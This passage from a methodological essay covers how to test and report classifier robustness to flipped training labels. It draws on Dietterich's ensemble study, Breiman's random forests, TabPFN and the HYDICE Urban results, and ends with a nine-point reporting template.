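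The study would also need many datasets. With six methods, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a single dataset would provide little evidence. Adding methods helps less if they are closely related. Each pair of dataset and shift should count as one observation, and the main result would be how the correlation varies across these pairs. Repeating the study with corrupted features would show whether another easy procedure predicts losses under real shifts better than flipping labels does.

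An experimenter could run a small first test on Lassance and De Bock's electricity data by drawing the training and validation sets from the first 85 per cent of the period and testing on the rest, almost 6,800 records. If the ranking of the selection rules on these later records were closer to their ranking with flipped labels than to their ranking with clean labels and random splits, that would be some evidence that flipping had captured part of a real shift.

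## Reporting results across several corruption levels

Two learning methods can swap ranks between corruption levels, so a comparison at one level may not hold at another. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm, with bagging, a simpler method. With clean labels, AdaBoost was significantly better on five of nine datasets and worse on none. With a fifth of the labels wrong, it was significantly worse on six and better on none.

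### Methods that change places

Dietterich tested three ways of building many decision trees and combining their votes. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement. Randomization trains every tree on all the records but chooses each split at random from the 20 best candidates. AdaBoost builds its trees in sequence, reweighting the records after each one.

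For the noise experiments, Dietterich gave exactly 0, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the records a wrong label, chosen uniformly from the other classes. The table gives the number of datasets on which the first method won, tied and lost, counting only significant differences as wins or losses.

| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against bagging | AdaBoost against randomization | Bagging against randomization | AdaBoost against a single tree |
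|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–4–0 | 6–2–1 | 3–3–3 | 6–3–0 |
| 5% | 1–3–5 | 2–4–3 | 5–3–1 | 3–3–3 |
| 10% | 1–2–6 | 1–3–5 | 6–2–1 | 2–4–3 |
| 20% | 0–3–6 | 0–4–5 | 2–7–0 | 3–0–6 |

The ranking of AdaBoost and bagging reverses at a corruption level somewhere below 5 per cent. Intermediate levels matter too, because an experimenter who compared bagging with randomization only at 0 and 20 per cent would think them about equally good and miss bagging's five or six wins at 5 and 10 per cent.

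The seven ties at 20 per cent may be partly due to errors in the test labels. Dietterich flipped labels before dividing the records into training and test sets, so both sets had errors and there was no distribution shift between them. Wrong test labels shrink every expected gap in accuracy by the factor s, which makes significant differences harder to find.

The study has two other weaknesses. Dietterich chose the nine datasets because at least one pair of methods had differed significantly on them, which may exaggerate the differences with clean labels. The significance test also gives too many false positives, as Dietterich warns. But neither weakness is likely to explain the reversal from five wins and no losses to six losses and no wins.

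AdaBoost declined because of how it weights training records. On one medical dataset, 560 of the 2,800 training records had wrong labels, and these soon carried half of the total weight. In bagging, each sample omits about 37 per cent of the records, so more than a third of the trees are trained without a given mislabeled record. With randomization, every tree is trained on all the mislabeled records. Dietterich suggested that this is why bagging did better than randomization under noise, but did not test the explanation.

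Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), used a design closer to that of Lassance and De Bock, with clean test labels. He set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing, then trained each method twice on the rest, once with the original labels and once with 5 per cent of them flipped. Over 50 repetitions on each of nine small datasets, AdaBoost's error rose by 1.6 to 48.9 per cent of its clean value. The error of the basic kind of random forest changed by between −6.6 and +7.9 per cent.

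Breiman does not list the error rates with flipped labels, but they can be roughly estimated from these increases and the clean error rates, which come mostly from separate runs. On the sonar dataset with clean labels, AdaBoost had an error of 15.6 per cent and the forest 15.9. With 5 per cent of the labels flipped, the errors would be about 18.0 for AdaBoost and 14.9 for the forest. On the ionosphere dataset, AdaBoost's error would rise from 6.4 to about 8.2 per cent, and the forest's from 7.1 to about 7.4. The forest already had the lower error on the other seven datasets, so with 5 per cent of the labels flipped it would have the lower error on all nine.

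### Recent results for boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Newer boosting algorithms differ from AdaBoost and from one another. The 2025 study *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* found that gradient boosting and XGBoost started with similar accuracy, but XGBoost was far less robust to flipped labels.

Lassance and De Bock found the opposite. At ρ = 0.05, gradient boosting lost an average of 0.8 percentage points over their 15 datasets, while XGBoost lost 0.3. Gradient boosting lost more than XGBoost on 12 of the 15. The two studies used different data, and probably different settings for the number and depth of the trees, so neither supports a general claim that XGBoost is fragile or robust.

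A method can also appear robust because it was never very accurate. In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) note that some boosting methods proven to tolerate uniform noise have low accuracy even on clean labels. Their own method minimises the worst-case error over distributions that resemble the training data, and it limits the influence of any single record. Their guarantee covers any pattern of label errors, but the bound loosens as the share of wrong labels grows.

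Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones, now compete with boosted trees. Given a new training set and a test record, they predict the label in a single pass, without further training. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that their untuned model outperformed the previous best model with tuning. Corrupting the validation set would therefore favour such a model over tuned ones, as it would favour Yuan and colleagues' method of early stopping.

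*TabPFN* (2025) examines an earlier model of this kind on simulated data, where the lowest possible error is known. Each classifier learned from a clean and a corrupted version of every training set. With clean labels, TabPFN matched the best possible classifier once it had more than 2,000 training records. At ρ = 0.3, it came close to the best possible classifier with 5,000 or more.

With two classes and ρ = 0.3, s is 0.4, so theory suggests that a learner needs about six times as many records to be as reliable as before. The observed increase, from 2,000 to 5,000 records, is smaller, but it only had to bring the learner close to its earlier performance, which is easier than matching it.

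*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) varies the share of wrong labels, the number of irrelevant features and the number of training records in two-class problems, and also concludes that TabPFN is highly robust. The simulations in *TabPFN* suggest that claims of robustness should state the sample size, because a model that is almost perfect at ρ = 0.3 with 5,000 records may be much less accurate with 500.

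### One dataset at six levels

Li and colleagues tested their methods on the HYDICE Urban image at six levels of corruption. The table shows the accuracy of four of the methods, in per cent, averaged over ten draws of the training set. GGF is the graph-based method that fuses all the features, R-EU is the selection rule that compares cases by robustness, KNN is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, and SVM is a support vector machine.

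| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGF | 94.4 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| SVM | 90.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 | 66.6 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| R-EU | 89.2 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| KNN | 86.3 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 83.5 |

With clean labels, GGF is the best of the four methods by a wide margin. It leads R-EU by 5.2 points at that level but trails it by 0.4 points at ρ = 0.1. Linear interpolation between these two levels puts the crossing at ρ = 0.093. GGF also falls behind KNN, at about ρ = 0.15.

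The figure of 0.093 is less precise than it looks. Li and colleagues give no measure of spread, and if the gap at ρ = 0.1 were wrong by one point in either direction, the crossing could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.11. The crossing of SVM and R-EU, which the same calculation puts near 0.02, is even less certain because Li and colleagues tested no corruption levels between 0 and 0.1, and accuracy may not fall in a straight line over that range.

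GGF and R-EU also cross only on this image. On the Salinas farmland and the Houston campus, R-EU was slightly ahead of GGF with clean labels and stayed ahead at every corruption level. An average over the three datasets would not show that GGF was clearly better on one of them when the labels were clean.

### What summary measures hide

A common way to condense such a table is to report the relative loss of accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy with clean labels and A is the accuracy at corruption level ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the relative loss is 3.2 per cent for KNN, 4.9 per cent for R-EU and 31.7 per cent for GGF. By this measure KNN is the most robust of the three, although R-EU is more accurate than KNN at every level.

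*Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2015) describes the extreme case of a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes. It is right half the time whatever the training labels are, so its relative loss of accuracy is zero. An almost perfect classifier that loses one percentage point of accuracy looks worse by this measure.

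They propose the equalized loss of accuracy instead, which divides the error at level ρ by the clean accuracy:

(1 − A)/A₀ = (A₀ − A)/A₀ + (1 − A₀)/A₀

The right-hand side is the relative loss plus a penalty for errors the classifier already made with clean labels. Lower values are better. The random guesser now scores 1, and a classifier that falls from 100 to 96 per cent scores 0.04. On HYDICE Urban at ρ = 0.5, R-EU scores 0.169 and KNN 0.192, so the measure correctly ranks R-EU ahead of KNN.

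But the new measure can also be misleading. At ρ = 0.1, it is 0.120 for GGF and 0.123 for R-EU, so GGF looks better even though R-EU is more accurate at that level. GGF scores well because of its high accuracy on clean labels, which doesn't help someone whose labels are corrupted. A user who knows the corruption level needs only the accuracy at that level.

Breiman's measure, the relative increase in error, has a different bias. It divides by the clean error, so it makes accurate classifiers look fragile. AdaBoost's error rose by 48.9 per cent on a dataset of congressional votes and by 10.3 per cent on one about liver disorders. But the clean errors were 4.8 and 30.7 per cent, so the increases were about 2.3 and 3.2 percentage points.

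Averaging accuracy over the corruption levels avoids these ratios, but which method scores highest can then depend on the levels chosen. The next table shows the HYDICE Urban results averaged over three ranges of levels.

| Levels in the average | GGF | R-EU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 80.1 | 87.5 |

GGF wins over the first range, the two tie over the second, and R-EU wins easily over the third. An unweighted average gives a dataset with half its labels wrong the same weight as a clean one, although Li and colleagues consider a level of 0.5 unlikely in practice. If a researcher can say how likely each level is, an average weighted by those probabilities gives the expected accuracy. Otherwise, the accuracies at each level are more informative.

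Overall accuracy can also hide a large drop in accuracy on a small class. On HYDICE Urban, Li and colleagues report that R-EU recognised 73 per cent of the soil pixels with clean labels and only 44 per cent at ρ = 0.5, while its overall accuracy fell by 4 points. Soil is the smallest class, with 64 training records. The exact figures are uncertain, because the accuracies listed for the five classes imply an overall accuracy of 91 per cent at ρ = 0 and 78 per cent at ρ = 0.5, whereas the main results give 89 and 85 per cent. The class figures may come from a single draw.

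### Making the levels comparable

Results at different levels are easier to compare if the levels differ only in the number of flips. Before any training, an experimenter can give every training and validation record a random number and a randomly chosen wrong label. At level ρ, the experimenter replaces the right label with the wrong one for the fraction ρ of records with the lowest numbers in each set. These flips are nested, so a record with a wrong label at one level has the same wrong label at all higher levels.

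For instance, with 700 training records, 35 labels are wrong at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.1, those 35 and another 35 are wrong. If the experimenter instead drew new flips for each level, the two sets would share only three or four records on average. Part of the change in accuracy would then depend on which labels happened to be flipped.

A single random draw of label flips may alter some very influential records, especially in a small dataset, so the experimenter should repeat the whole procedure with new random numbers. For a fixed number of runs, a new draw for each new split usually gives a more precise average than several draws on fewer splits. Several draws on the same split show how much of the variation comes from the flips.

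All methods should learn from the same splits and the same label flips, so that the experimenter can analyse the difference between two methods within each run. Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across 15 splits, mostly because some test sets are harder than others, but the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. The standard error of the average difference is then about 0.13 points, compared with about 0.73 if the methods had used different splits.

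The smaller figure is too low because random splits of one dataset overlap. When each training set contains 70 per cent of the records, any two share about half of the full dataset, so the 15 results are not independent. A correction by Nadeau and Bengio (2003) accounts for this with a term that depends on the ratio of test to training records. With 15 per cent of the records used for testing, the corrected standard error is 0.27 points instead of 0.13.

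*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows how to report paired differences over many datasets. It compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets, on clean data and under eight kinds of disturbance, none of them uniform label flipping. For each condition, the study averages ten runs per dataset, takes the difference between the two models on each dataset, and gives a 95 per cent interval for the mean difference. Here are three of the nine conditions:

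| Condition | TabPFN's average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.047 |
| The disturbance with the largest lead | 0.046 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
| The disturbance with the widest interval | 0.020 | −0.014 to 0.051 |

The last interval includes zero, so the data do not establish which model is better under that disturbance, although TabPFN's average is higher. Between the other two intervals, TabPFN's lead grew from 0.026 to 0.046, which suggests that the disturbance harmed XGBoost more. Testing this requires calculating the change in the lead on each dataset and giving an interval for the average change, not just comparing the two published intervals by eye.

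### Tests over many datasets and levels

A claim about datasets in general needs a test that counts each dataset once, however many splits and draws the experimenter made. Demšar (2006), a widely used guide to such tests, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods and the Friedman test, followed by pairwise comparisons, for three or more. The Friedman test ranks the methods within each dataset. Walmsley used the Wilcoxon test.

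Sáez and colleagues' results show why the exact claim matters. They compared C4.5, a decision-tree algorithm, with a support vector machine on 32 datasets, first with clean training labels and then with exactly 10 per cent of them flipped.

| | C4.5 | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, clean labels | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| Mean accuracy, 10% wrong | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| Datasets won, clean labels | 12 | 20 |
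| Datasets won, 10% wrong | 16 | 16 |

The averages changed order, but the methods changed order on only four individual datasets, and at 10 per cent noise each method was more accurate on half of them. These results give no reason to expect C4.5 to be more accurate on a new dataset with a tenth of its labels wrong.

The support vector machine lost more percentage points of accuracy than C4.5 on 24 of the 32 datasets (sign test, p = 0.007). It was therefore more sensitive to wrong labels here, but its initial lead was often large enough for it to remain more accurate. On the vowel dataset, for example, its accuracy fell from 99.3 to 87.1 per cent, while that of C4.5 fell from 78.6 to 74.9 per cent.

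Testing several methods at several levels also raises the chance of a false positive. Lassance and De Bock compare six selection rules with the single best at three corrupted levels, which takes 18 tests. Holm's method, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by 18, the next by 17 and so on, so the smallest must be under 0.0028 to stay below 0.05. A sign test on 15 datasets gives a p-value that low only with at least 14 wins, and none of the rules had more than 12.

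Such a correction is stricter than necessary when results at different levels are closely related, as they are with shared splits and nested flips. An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by choosing one main quantity before seeing the results. To test whether method A gains on method B as corruption rises, for example, the experimenter can fit a line to A's lead over B on each dataset and test the slopes across datasets. This takes one test for each pair of methods rather than one for each level.

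### The same ρ on different datasets

The same corruption level can be mild for one dataset and severe for another, partly because datasets differ in their number of classes, K. At ρ = 0.4, s is 0.2 with two classes and 0.56 with ten. To give every dataset the same s, an experimenter can set ρ = (1 − s)(K − 1)/K. For s = 0.6, this gives ρ = 0.2 with two classes, 0.32 with five and 0.37 with fifteen.

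The effect of a given corruption level ρ also depends on class balance. With two classes, if ρ equals the share of the rarer class, exactly half of the records labelled as the rarer class belong to the more common one.

Size is a third reason, as the TabPFN simulations showed, and how well the features separate the classes is probably a fourth. GGF's results on the three datasets of Li and colleagues show that s alone is a poor guide to the harm:

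| Dataset | Classes | s at ρ = 0.5 | GGF, clean labels | GGF, ρ = 0.5 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDICE Urban | 5 | 0.38 | 94.4 | 64.5 | 30 |
| Salinas | 6 | 0.40 | 99.0 | 84.0 | 15 |
| GRSS2013 | 15 | 0.46 | 97.1 | 58.0 | 39 |

GGF lost the most on the dataset with the highest s. Matching s across datasets therefore removes one difference between them but does not make them equally hard. Researchers can also run a reference method with fixed settings, such as a random forest, on every dataset. Its loss of accuracy gives readers a rough idea of how much harder the corruption made each task.

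### A reporting template

A report on an experiment with flipped labels should cover nine points.

1. The flipping rule. State whether the experiment changes an exact share of the labels or each label with probability ρ, whether the new label can equal the old one, and how the numbers are rounded. *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (2026) does part of this well. It multiplies ρ by the number of training records, rounds the result, and draws that many records without replacement. It also uses a separate random seed for the label noise, so other researchers can redraw the flips and keep everything else the same.
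2. The corrupted sets. Say whether the training, validation and test labels contain flips, and which labels each method used for tuning. If possible, add results with only the training labels corrupted and with only the validation labels corrupted.
3. The levels and the reasons for them. Include zero and at least one level of 0.05 or lower, because several of the reversals described here happen below 0.1. If there is an estimate of how many labels are wrong in the field of application, include that level too. Present levels far above it separately, as a test of where each method breaks down.
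4. The datasets. Give the number of training records, the number of classes, the size of the smallest class and the value of s at each level.
5. Absolute accuracy for each method, dataset and level, at least in a supplement. Relative losses and averages can accompany these figures but should not replace them. If a rare class matters, report its accuracy separately.
6. Crossings. For each important pair of methods, name the two neighbouring levels between which the order changes, and say on how many datasets it changes. An interpolated value such as 0.093 needs an interval.
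7. Uncertainty. Give the number of splits and of flip draws, intervals for the paired differences, the number of comparisons, and the correction used. For a claim about robustness, give an interval for the change in the difference between levels.
8. A structured alternative. Repeat the comparison with at least one realistic pattern of errors at the same share of wrong labels. For a table of patient records, a simple choice is to train a weak classifier on separate data and use some of its mistakes as the wrong labels. If the ranking changes, report both rankings.
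9. A claim that matches the test. The HYDICE Urban results support this sentence: "With uniformly flipped training labels and clean test labels, R-EU had a higher mean accuracy than GGF at every tested level from 0.1 to 0.5, and a lower one at 0." They do not support "R-EU is more robust to distribution shift than GGF", because the experiment included only one kind of shift.
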